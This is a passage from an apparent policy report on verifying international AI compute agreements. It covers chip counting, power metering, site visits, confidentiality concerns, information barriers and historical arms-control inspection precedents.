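Published estimates of when AI inspections could begin differ. Scher and Thiergart rate counting chips by identifier as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two. They also want security cameras inside. Data centres already have these, so a host could share the footage, though Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or alters any. MIRI, which published their work, says in its 2026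 *Summary* of it that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras "almost immediately".

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats inspections as a distant goal. He places trial audits of data centres in the last of five phases in building an international AI agency, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The inspections he describes would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might look at randomly chosen chips or racks, only to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of hardware lists as low because they would require a central body with the power to demand them.

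The disagreement is mostly about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments everywhere want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call such assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings. By "highly feasible" they mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. That seems right for counting chips, but it is little evidence that a government would admit the inspectors.

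Krawec's objection applies less to timed visits, because two states could exchange lists directly, but Belfield's doubts apply more. He expects an agency of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage, and a visit by Chinese engineers to an American site would raise those fears. Timed visits require less than these proposals, which aim to track chips for years, but nobody has rated the feasibility of pausing a commercial training run for foreign visitors.

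### Observers at military exercises

European states have long invited rivals to watch military manoeuvres on dates announced in advance. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, they and their North American partners agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, and let each host decide whether to invite observers. The Vienna Document, an agreement within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, made the rules much stricter.

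Under the 1999 edition (OSCE, 2005), a state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that reaches 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Equivalent notice of the March run would be due by 18 January. The notice of an exercise includes its purpose, the number of troops, the area, and the start and end of each phase. If the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must invite every other member to send up to two observers.

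The host must let the observers watch from when the exercise reaches that size until it finally falls below it. At the start, the host briefs them on any changes since the notice and gives them a map and a daily schedule, then updates them at least once a day. They can see units from every participating division and talk to commanders and soldiers. They may bring binoculars and cameras if the host approves them. At the end, they meet the host's officials to discuss what they saw.

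Much of this would suit a training run. Developers often change their plans, so a briefing on changes would keep honest revisions from looking like deception. A final meeting would let the host explain a strange meter reading before the visitors report it.

The size threshold is easier to abuse. The Belarusian and Russian exercise Zapad-2025 was subject to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). Belarus first announced more than 13,000 troops, enough to oblige it to invite observers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*. It later halved the number and moved the exercise further from the border. That ended the obligation, as Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) explains, but Belarus invited all the Vienna Document states anyway. Observers attended as guests, with no right to be there. A host could do the same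 with an AI training run by declaring it slightly too small for compulsory visits and then inviting the rival on the host's terms.

### Two nuclear tests with the rival present

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the closest precedent for scientists measuring a rival's secret work at an agreed time. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree how to check the size of an explosion. The Reagan administration considered distant earthquake sensors too inaccurate and wanted to measure each test on site.

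According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior weapons scientists from both countries went to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They decided to settle the matter by experiment, with each side exploding one device at its own test site while the other measured the explosion. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

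The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses showed how quickly it shortened. A bigger explosion crushed it faster. The cable measured the shock in the rock, so it did not have to reveal how the device worked.

Visitors had to bring a lot of equipment. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show American crews in July 1988 loading 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. On 17 August the Americans carried out their test in Nevada. In a statement that day, the White House said each side's scientists, technicians and observers would be at the other's site to measure the explosions and discuss the results (Reagan Library, 1988).

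The Soviet test followed on 14 September. The White House then declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), though it was hardly neutral, since it had been promoting the method. But the Soviet Union did accept on-site measurements of larger tests in a new verification protocol, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it.

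Timed visits suit nuclear tests far better than training runs. Visitors to a nuclear test saw the whole event because the explosion was over almost instantly, but in the March example inspectors would be inside for perhaps three of the run's 92 days. The nuclear scientists also measured the quantity the treaty limited, while the power and chips in a data centre are only indirect signs of how capable the model will be. Finally, a developer could pause a training run when the inspectors leave and finish it somewhere else, which is impossible with an explosion.

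The experiment may be more useful as a model for testing instruments than for monitoring each run. Both sides measured explosions at the test sites, which let them check their distant sensors against the results. The United States and China could each host a one-day training run on 10,000 chips, measure it with both sides' meters, and compare the readings with the operator's own records. These runs would supply the site-wide power measurements that researchers still lack and show how far pauses and row tests can be trusted. They would also cost much less than interrupting a commercial run.

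Some participants valued the contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. AI researchers from rival countries already meet at conferences, so they might gain less from such contact than weapons scientists who had never worked together did.

### A visit staged for the observer

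In September 2025 two American officers watched part of the Zapad-2025 exercise at a Belarusian training ground. The Belarusian defence minister told them, "We'll show you whatever you're interested in," according to The Moscow Times' *US Military Officers Visit Belarus to Observe Zapad 2025 Exercises* (2025). The Vienna Document would not have obliged him to keep that offer. Under its rules, observers may ask for changes to the programme, and the host agrees "if possible". The host also guides the observers and can exclude restricted sites.

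A host that controlled its visitors' route could show them one hall full of working chips and keep them out of five half-empty ones. It could also run pointless work for the day, as it could for an overflight. Random checks throughout the site would expose the empty halls, and a continuous power meter would reveal that the work ran only during the visit. Both checks depend on rights that the two sides write down in advance. If the host can refuse access to a particular rack on the day, the sample is no longer random. The host might have good reasons to shield some equipment under managed access, but it should then have to offer another way to check it.

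A host could spend three months training a worthless model on useless data, and the chip count, the power readings, the pause and the row test would all give the right results, no matter which racks were chosen. Only tests of the finished model could reveal the deception.

Real activity with a false stated purpose has also misled observers of armies. In early 2022, nearly 30,000 Russian troops took part in joint exercises in Belarus that masked preparations for the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. An observer could have counted those troops correctly and still misjudged why they were there.

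That history helps explain why some states stayed away in 2025. A Belarusian official said that Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had declined their invitations, according to Pozirk's *US diplomat monitors Zapad-2025 drill in Minsk region* (2025). Later that month, the OSCE (2025) circulated a statement made on behalf of the organisers, which dismissed European complaints about a lack of transparency as absurd. A state invited to observe a training run on the host's terms would face the same choice. Attending may lend credibility to a show, but refusing lets the host say that it had nothing to hide. The invitation is worth more if the visit includes a test that the host could fail in front of the observers.

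### A run that continues at another site

A host can move a training run to another site by sending a file, without moving any chips. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and saving everything needed to resume training takes 14 bytes per parameter. The file would be 14 terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send it in about 19 minutes. The visitors in June would correctly report that the declared site now serves customers, while the run continued in another province.

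Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides could monitor the network traffic in and out of a data centre, partly to detect models leaving it. In a stronger measure they describe, the operator would divide chips into small groups of, say, 128 and limit each group's outside connection, leaving it fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to exchange training updates with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

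The two states could apply a similar limit to the whole site throughout a declared run. At one gigabit per second, the 14-terabyte file would take 31 hours to send, and frequent exchanges with another large site would become impractical. The operator could load most of its training data before the run. An employee could still carry the file out on a few hard drives, which are much easier to hide than a rack of chips.

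Inspectors can also use the mid-run visit to test whether the site is sharing the work with other sites. The operator disconnects the outside network for ten minutes. If the chips depend on constant updates from another site, they should stall. Like a search for matching dips in power, this test would miss sites that exchange results only occasionally.

Visitors to one site may see little of an activity that takes place in several countries or regions. About 30,000 troops took part in the military exercise Zapad-2025, according to estimates reported by the Arms Control Association, but only some 8,000 of them were in Belarus. An observer who saw every soldier in Belarus would have seen about a quarter of the troops. Similarly, a visitor to one data centre sees only part of a training run that is split across several.

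### Reinforcement learning without a clear start or end

Timed visits require the host to name a start date, and reinforcement learning may not have one. A developer can begin it on part of a cluster while the main training run is still going, stop for a week to test the model, resume with new tasks, and continue after customers have started using an early version. If the visitors ask to see the end of training, the developer may honestly not know when that will be.

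The row test would also become harder to interpret. Many of the chips generate attempts at tasks, and these chips do not always have to wait for each other. If the operator switched off a row of them, the rest of the site might hardly react, just as if the site were serving customers.

The Vienna Document deals with a somewhat similar problem by using an exercise's size to define which part of it is observed. For AI, compulsory visits could begin once more than 20,000 chips were working on one model, and remain possible until the number fell below 20,000 for the last time. But observers can count soldiers in a field, whereas they cannot see which model a chip is working on, so the host would have to tell them when the project crossed the threshold, and they would have little way to check.

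Under the Vienna Document, a state need not invite observers to an exercise held without advance notice to its own troops unless the exercise lasts longer than 72 hours. A similar exemption for short training runs would spare AI developers from inviting foreign observers to every brief experiment, but it would also let a host avoid visits entirely by training a model in a series of two-day bursts.

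The two states could instead schedule visits at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months at each large declared site. The host would describe all the training it had done there since the last visit and what it expected to do next. The visitors could still count chips and compare energy use with the host's account, but they would no longer be checking whether a particular run had started or finished.

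## What each measure gives away to competitors

An inspector who counts the host's chips also sees how the operator has cooled and connected them. Much of what would reassure a rival state would also interest the operator's competitors, who may be in the rival state, a third country or the host state itself. The commercial damage from revealing a fact depends partly on how many people already know it and partly on who learns it.

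### Eight secrets and their value

Operators and AI developers would want to protect at least eight kinds of information:

1. Total capacity limits the size of the next model and the number of customers a company can serve. Suppliers who know how much a company is about to build can charge it more for chips, land or electricity.
2. Utilisation determines costs. A developer whose chips achieve 50% of their peak rate needs half as much chip time for a run as one whose chips achieve 25%. A competitor who knew the figure could estimate how far that developer can cut its prices.
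3. Start and end dates hint at a release. Testing and further training follow the main run, so a competitor who knows when it ended can guess the launch month and bring its own product forward.
4. Chip types and supply show which manufacturers a company depends on and how many of the newest chips it has. Other suppliers could use this in negotiations.
5. Cooling and network designs lower the electricity bill and reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. They can take years to develop, but an engineer may be able to copy parts of them after a good look.
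6. Customers who rent chips are targets for competing offers. Some would not want their own competitors to know how much computing they buy.
7. Model design includes the number of parameters and how the developer arranges them. Knowing what worked would spare a competitor many failed experiments.
8. Model parameters are the product itself. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model without paying to train it.

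The table compares how much of this each measure exposes. The entries are judgements based on how each measure works, since nobody seems to have tested any of them for commercial leaks. "Fast" readings are those taken at least twice a second.

| Secret | Already public? | Hourly power readings | Fast power readings | Overflights | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Roughly, for many large sites | Exposed | Exposed | Roughly exposed | Exposed |
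| Utilisation | Rarely | Idle periods exposed, efficiency protected | Same as hourly | Mostly protected | Partly exposed by reference tests |
| Start and end dates | Sometimes, after release | Exposed if the load changes | Usually exposed | Mostly protected | Exposed |
| Chip types and supply | Partly, from announcements | Protected | Protected | Protected | Exposed |
| Cooling and network design | Outdoor cooling only | Mostly protected | Mostly protected | Outdoor cooling exposed | Exposed |
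| Customers | Some large contracts | Pattern of demand exposed | Pattern of demand exposed | Protected | Names possibly exposed |
| Model design | Mostly for openly released models | Protected | One clue exposed | Protected | Protected unless visitors read the code |
| Model parameters | Only for openly released models | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected unless visitors reach a copy |

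Hourly power readings give away the most at sites that do other work besides the declared run. Suppose a hall that serves customers draws 20 MW more in the afternoon than at night in March, and 30 MW more in June. A competitor would guess that daytime use had grown by about half, well before the company published sales figures. The guess would be useful, though it could be wrong if the company had changed its chips or models.

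The table lists chip types as protected from the meter, but the host still reveals them in the declaration that must accompany the readings.

Site visits give away the most to competitors and overflights the least, since satellites and building permits have already exposed most of what is outdoors. On a visit, a network engineer could learn a lot from the cables between racks, and that knowledge would stay useful for years, whereas the end date of a training run loses most of its value once the model is on sale.

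### Why a site meter does not reveal the model

Researchers have held probes close to AI chips, recorded their electromagnetic emissions or power draw, and worked out features of a model's design, such as the number and type of its layers. In some experiments with small chips, they also recovered model parameters. An operator could reasonably fear that a rival's power meter would reveal the same information.

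But those researchers had advantages that a rival reading a site meter would lack. They measured one chip at a time, often with millions of readings a second, and many could practise on an identical chip first. In the 50 milliseconds or more that a site's load takes to change, each chip in the earlier 150 MW example performs about 44 trillion operations, and the meter combines the power they use with that of every other chip. No one appears to have published an attempt to recover a model's design from site readings, so this argument rests on how meters work rather than on experimental results.

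The amount of data sets a firmer limit. Two readings a second, stored as two bytes each, add up to about 32 megabytes over a 92-day run. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, roughly 60,000 times as much, so no method of analysis could extract a full copy of the model from the readings.

A fast meter does leak one clue about the design, which is the length of the training cycle. By a common rule of thumb:

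*operations per cycle ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per cycle*

The 150 MW site performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If its power rises and falls once a second, the model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it processes per cycle is about 10¹⁹. That would fit a model with a trillion parameters and 10 million tokens per cycle, or one with 250 billion parameters and 40 million tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those in use count.

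The estimate also carries the fourfold uncertainty of converting megawatts to operations, so a competitor could learn little about the model from the cycle alone. But a competitor who already knew the number of tokens per cycle, perhaps from a former employee, could use the cycle to calculate the model's rough size.

The risk increases as instruments move closer to the chips. Meters inside the racks would avoid the problem of smoothed power, but they would record fewer chips at once and could pick up faster changes. A visitor with a concealed probe would be even closer to the conditions of the published experiments. Controlling what visitors bring in therefore matters more for protecting a model's design than whether the site meter takes two readings a second or twenty.

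### Non-disclosure agreements and confidential contracts

American companies often start guarding information about a data centre before they buy the land. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with apparent shell companies, which can hide the real developer. A separate study found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres.

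In Mason County, Kentucky, a man offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres but would not give his name or say which company he represented. The farmer could learn the project's purpose, timeline and size only by signing an NDA, which still would not have named the company. The farmer refused. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the mayor spent months asking developers to let him share details of a project, but they said no, citing competition.

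The industry says secrecy keeps competitors from learning about strategies and planned projects before the company announces them. This makes sense for land, because sellers who know that a rich company needs their field can raise the price. It applies less to a declared site, which already has a building and a known address. But some of the agreements Kainz examined can last for years after the first proposal, and many require officials to limit the release of records as far as the law allows.

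Companies also keep these facts from local residents, who have blocked projects in several places. The Mason County official who managed the land deals said that publicity would create "a huge mess" that companies want to avoid. An operator may therefore describe information as commercially sensitive when it is mainly worried about local opposition. A rival state's promise to keep the data from other AI companies would not address that worry.

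A data centre's total capacity is hard to hide for long because someone has to supply its electricity. While the Mason County developer was still anonymous, a local power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted to connect a 2.2-gigawatt data centre by 2031.

Electricity contracts are often confidential too. Large customers in the United States can negotiate individual prices with a utility, usually subject to approval by a state commission. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, reviewed 40 commission proceedings on such contracts with data centres and found that commissions grant utilities' requests for confidentiality almost automatically, so outsiders can't easily calculate whether other customers are paying part of the data centres' bills. Utilities are also reluctant to give load forecasts for individual sites, saying the figures are proprietary.

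This secrecy is valuable partly in bargaining. Martin and Peskoe note that a company may negotiate with several utilities at once to find out which can supply power soonest. A second utility that knew the first one's terms would have an advantage. Shared meter readings would reveal only how much electricity the site used, not the price or terms. But they would show a utility's competitors how much of the forecast demand had appeared.

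### European energy data: open to governments, closed to the public

The European Union already collects energy data on individual data centres and withholds them from competitors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report once a year on every site with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. They must give the site's location, floor area, opening month and total energy use, as well as the share used by computing equipment and the energy from backup generators.

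Under Article 5 of the regulation, the Commission can see all the reports, and each member state can see those from its own territory. The public can see only national and EU totals. The Commission and the member states must treat every figure for an individual site as confidential information that affects the commercial interests of the site's owner and operator.

The rule covers even old, coarse data. Operators report each calendar year's data by 15 May of the following year, so a site's electricity use in January 2025 would reach the database up to 16 months later, as part of an annual total. If that total counts as a commercial secret, operators would surely consider hourly readings from a current training run secret too.

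The origin of the rule is disputed. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the Commission's first draft, from December 2023, said only that the Commission would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording that would also stop people from obtaining site data through freedom of information requests. The final text included this wording almost word for word. A Commission spokeswoman denied that it was copied verbatim, according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*. Microsoft told the journalists that it supports more transparency but wants to protect confidential business information.

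Ten legal scholars consulted for the investigation said the rule could break EU transparency law. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should judge case by case which facts deserve protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

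Reporters also tested the rule by requesting the site data in all 27 member states, according to *Data Centre Silence* (2026) by Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom. Many authorities refused because they considered the data confidential or did not have them, as TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* recounts. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention. The treaty's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether to accept the case, according to Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026).

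The Commission has moved to publish efficiency grades for individual sites. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* explains that in the July 2026 draft, a site earns an A if its total energy use is at most 1.15 times that of its computing equipment, and a G if the ratio is above 1.90. An observer needs this overhead ratio to estimate computing from a meter reading, so the grades would make one of the smaller secrets public, though only as a range. Total consumption would stay confidential. On 10 November a Spanish member of the European Parliament asked for consumption figures for each site, according to the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*.

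Only 36% of eligible data centres had reported by April 2026, even with the confidentiality clause in force, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. Schmidt and Joyner cite people close to the Commission who say it fears that operators would stop reporting if it published site data. However, 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had voluntarily made their electricity use public, which suggests that an annual total is not always a valuable secret.

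Journalists have also tried to estimate the missing figures. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars*, used planning documents, satellite images, commercial data and operators' own statements to assess about 2,900 active and planned sites in 32 countries. They estimated that Europe's data centres currently consume 77 terawatt-hours a year. The Commission's figure for 2025, cited by Stanciuc, is 20.7 terawatt-hours. The two totals cover different sets of countries, and the Commission's database lacked most eligible sites, so the difference does not show which total is wrong. But a difference this large suggests that a competitor would learn much more from real meter readings than from the estimates already in circulation.

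### From a rival government to its companies

The EU rules give site data to the authorities that regulate the operator. An AI agreement would give it to a rival government with its own AI companies to support. Operators would therefore have to consider three recipients, who would use the same facts differently.

The rival government wants to know how fast the host is advancing. It does not usually sell chatbots, so it would not profit directly from knowing the month a product will launch. But it may use what it learns about the host's total capacity to decide how much to spend on its own developers, or use a chip list to identify suppliers the host could not easily replace.

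The observing state's companies could profit more directly, and a ban on passing them the data might not prevent this. The people best able to interpret a training run's power readings tend to work for AI developers, so the government may have to hire them as advisers, and they may later return to their old jobs. Officials can also reveal a fact without releasing any documents. For example, if a government tells its own developers to have a model ready by August, they can infer roughly when it expects the rival's model to be ready.

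Once a newspaper publishes the readings, every competitor has them, including the host's domestic ones. An American developer may worry more about another American company learning its launch date than about a Chinese company learning it, because the two American companies compete for the same customers. START's ban on publishing missile telemetry guarded against a similar leak, but American and Soviet missile makers were not competing for each other's customers.

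If the host publishes a fact itself, perhaps to impress investors, it can no longer claim that showing that fact to a rival causes commercial harm. For instance, companies often announce a new site's planned capacity, and sometimes how many chips it will hold.

For publicly traded companies, some of these facts could also move the share price. Suppose a company has told investors that a new model will arrive in the autumn, and the hourly readings show that its 92-day training run stopped on day 40 and never resumed. A foreign official who saw the readings could sell the shares, or tip off a friend, before other investors knew. The company's home regulator might have no practical way to punish anyone.

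Securities law doesn't forbid companies to share such facts with a government. Regulation FD, the American rule on selective disclosure, mainly targets companies that tell analysts or certain investors important news before everyone else. But under EU law, a company may delay publishing market-sensitive information only while it can keep that information confidential, so a leak in the rival's capital could force the company to announce it earlier than planned. Privately owned AI developers avoid some of these duties, but many rent computing from listed companies, whose investors would also care if a large customer stopped using the chips it rents.

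### Industry secrecy and the biological weapons protocol

The United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and one reason it gave was that companies feared exposing their secrets. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Under the final draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations anywhere.

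American drug companies opposed the random visits. A production plant may depend on a particular strain of microbe and its exact growing conditions, and a visitor could in principle carry away the strain in a tiny sample. A visitor to a data centre could similarly carry away model parameters on a hard drive. The companies were more willing to accept investigations prompted by a serious suspicion, but timed visits to a data centre would be routine, like the visits they opposed.

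The draft largely accommodated them, mainly by letting the host decide how much access visitors would get on random visits. But on 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other states did not go ahead without the United States, and the talks collapsed the following month.

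Business secrecy was only part of the explanation. Mahley also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes, and a legitimate vaccine plant may be able to switch to weapons and back without leaving much evidence. Supporters answered that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier, but the technical objection was serious and would have applied even if companies had no secrets to protect.

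The American government also had secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without the germs, and assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment. The government called this defensive research, but inspections under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention might have drawn attention to it. The new Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral arms control. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, but Western states refused.

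European governments were willing to continue with the draft protocol, although some of them also had large drug companies to protect. This suggests that industry secrecy alone would probably not have stopped it. Concerns about secrecy did weaken the draft's rules on access, and they gave a government that already had several other objections a reason it could easily defend in public. A host state that did not want foreigners near its military computing could cite its AI companies' secrets in the same way.

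The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, brought routine international inspections to private chemical plants, which have valuable secrets. The main American chemical trade association helped work out the inspection rules and lobbied for ratification. Its members had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that didn't join. The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention offered drug companies no comparable benefit.

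## Ways to limit what the observer learns

The inspection rules that the chemical industry helped to write also limit what inspectors may see, record and take home. The host of a training run could ask for similar limits on visits and restrict the data its power meters send out. Every such safeguard leaves the observer with less evidence, and for a few, that loss outweighs the protection they give the host.

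### Coarser, later and combined readings

Hourly averages hide the length of the training cycle, the only clue to a model's design that a site meter reveals. But they also remove the observer's best evidence that the site is training a model, because detecting the cycle takes at least two readings a second. Rounding does less harm to the observer's evidence. If the meter reported the March run's 130 MW to the nearest 10 MW, the error would be at most 5 MW, or about 4%. That hardly matters to an observer who can convert megawatts to operations only to within a factor of four, but it would obscure small changes in customer demand.

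Delaying the release of power readings protects information that is sensitive only for a limited time. If the observer received the readings for March to May in September, nobody could use them to predict an August launch. But the observer also couldn't respond to an odd April reading with a visit that month, and the host might have started a much larger run by the time the data arrived. The meter's signatures would keep the host from editing the data during the delay, but the host could still refuse to hand it over.

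A host with several data centres could report only their total power draw. Suppose five sites draw 130 MW each. An observer who saw only the 650 MW total could not tell which site was training and which was serving customers. The observer would still notice a training run starting at an idle site, because the total would jump by about 100 MW. With 20 such sites, the same jump would be only 4% of the total, and hot weather or a busy week could hide it. The observer also couldn't check the total against a photograph of one building or a visit to it. An observer who already knew the load at all the other sites could subtract it from the total to find the load at the remaining one.

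Under another arrangement, a neutral custodian receives the raw readings and passes on only what the two states have agreed to share. The custodian can answer a new question later, such as whether the site paused on 12 April, without releasing the rest of the record. However, the observer must rely on the custodian's analysis and cannot search the readings for something nobody thought to ask about. Holding every site's raw data would also make the custodian a target for spies.

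An information barrier replaces the custodian's staff with sealed equipment at the site, which analyses the readings and reports only whether the declaration is correct. The observer does not see the evidence behind the answer, including anything that might explain a surprising result.

### Power plans for grid operators

Grid operators face a milder version of this problem. They need to know how much power a data centre will draw, but the data centre's operator doesn't want to describe its work. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme in which each side sends the other a single message for the next day. The grid operator sends a set of power schedules that its network can safely supply. The data-centre operator picks a schedule within those limits and sends back its planned power for every 15 minutes.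 Its message also gives the time windows in which training may pause to save a copy of the model, and how much power use is expected to drop each time. The scheme works without the data-centre operator describing its jobs or the grid operator sharing a model of its network.

The researchers tested the scheme only in simulations, including one with a 300 MW training site and two 50 MW inference sites. The scheme would hide less from a rival than its title suggests, because a plan in 15-minute steps reveals the load about as well as hourly readings do, and a warning that the site will pause to save a model reveals that it is training one.

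Those warnings could still be useful between rivals. The host could announce the windows in advance, and the observer could check whether the power drops when it should. Liu and colleagues assume that saving takes 15 to 30 minutes, which even a slow meter would detect, but some pauses last only seconds and a slow meter could miss them. A host could also schedule fake pauses. The scheme doesn't guard against this, because a grid operator has little reason to suspect that a data centre is lying about what it computes.

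### One run reported in three ways

The March run from the earlier example uses 100,000 H100s, draws 130 MW and lasts 92 days. A meter on the site's power supply takes two readings a second. The host could send the observer every reading, send only hourly averages, or feed the readings into a sealed device.

Suppose the device returns "consistent" for a day if the site drew between 115 and 145 MW in at least 22 of the 24 hours and a training cadence was present for most of the day. Otherwise it returns "not consistent". The thresholds are invented for this example, and nobody appears to have built such a device for a data centre.

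| | Raw 2 Hz trace | Hourly averages | Sealed device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 15.9 million readings | 2,208 readings | 92 answers |
| Start and end | To within seconds | To within an hour | To within a day or so |
| Size | Average load, as accurate as the meter | The same | Somewhere between 115 and 145 MW |
| Kind of work | The cadence points to training | A flat load, which could be many things | The cadence points to training, if the device works |
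| Secrets that leave the site | Exact dates, every crash, the cycle length | Dates and long interruptions | The days on which something went wrong |

With the raw power trace, the observer can run any test and repeat the analysis in five years with better methods. That is also the host's main reason to refuse, since it cannot take the trace back if later methods reveal more. Hourly averages reveal nearly as much about the run's dates and size while hiding the cycle length, but the observer cannot use them to distinguish the run from a cryptocurrency mine.

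The sealed device releases less information than hourly averages but gives the observer better evidence about the kind of work a site is doing, because it tests the readings for the cadence that averaging would destroy and only then withholds them. A site that only served customers would rarely pass this test, if real sites behave like those Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

The device's weakness is that it applies one fixed test. A host that wanted to exaggerate its progress could study the test and design pointless work to pass it. The device would then report "consistent" every day, although an observer with the raw trace might notice that the rhythm was suspiciously regular. If an honest host began to smooth its power use, the device might return "not consistent" for the rest of the run, and neither side could tell from the answers what had changed.

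The two states therefore need to agree in advance what happens after a bad answer. Kimpson compares an alarm from his single-chip monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. For the March run, the device could store the last 30 days of readings, and the two sides could open the file for a failed day together. This would reveal only one day out of 92, but that is enough to work out the cycle length. The host might prefer to explain the failure during a visit.

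More frequent answers also reveal more. A device that reported every minute would show the run's crashes almost as well as a meter. Reporting only at the end of May would reveal almost nothing about the run's troubles, but the observer would have to wait three months to learn whether the run had happened.

### Why a sealed device is hard to trust

The host has to worry that a device built by the observer secretly stores or transmits the raw readings, while the observer has to worry that a device built by the host returns "consistent" whatever the meter reads. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it, and perhaps develop it together. They add that a host may want to check the content of whatever leaves the site as well as the quantity.

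Nuclear researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that it is genuine, but the state cannot let the inspector learn how it works. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one solution, which is to measure the object behind an information barrier that shows only "pass" or "fail".

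Britain and Norway began developing such a barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the design could not draw on warhead secrets. Each country built a prototype from a jointly agreed design (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). In June 2009 they took both prototypes to an exercise at a mock dismantlement site, which was the technology's first field test, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

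A later version checks whether the plutonium in a sample contains more than an agreed share of the isotope plutonium-239. The team tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and then improved the analysis (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). They also wrote the software in both a high-level and a low-level programming language to see which was easier to check. After eight years, they still described the barrier as a research tool. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team did not yet know how to interpret its result for an unknown object in the field.

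Much of the difficulty comes from modern chips, whose millions of parts are too small for an inspector to examine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built without modern chips. It has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre across, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal, and the result appears as a number on a row of lights.

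To test the circuit, the researchers sent neutrons through a piece of metal and counted those that arrived in two short time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons due in the first window and few of those due in the second, so the ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, gave a ratio of 0.372. A fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482, a difference of six times the statistical uncertainty. An extra uranium foil of a thickness unknown to the inspectors would keep them from calculating the object's composition from the counts.

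This is good evidence that a very simple device can reject a crude fake, but weaker evidence that inspectors could use one on a warhead. The researchers tested flat pieces of uranium, with no plutonium and no realistic shapes, and their main result uses data from only the two days when the neutron source was stable. They also did not settle how to certify the components or how to check the detector and cables that feed the circuit.

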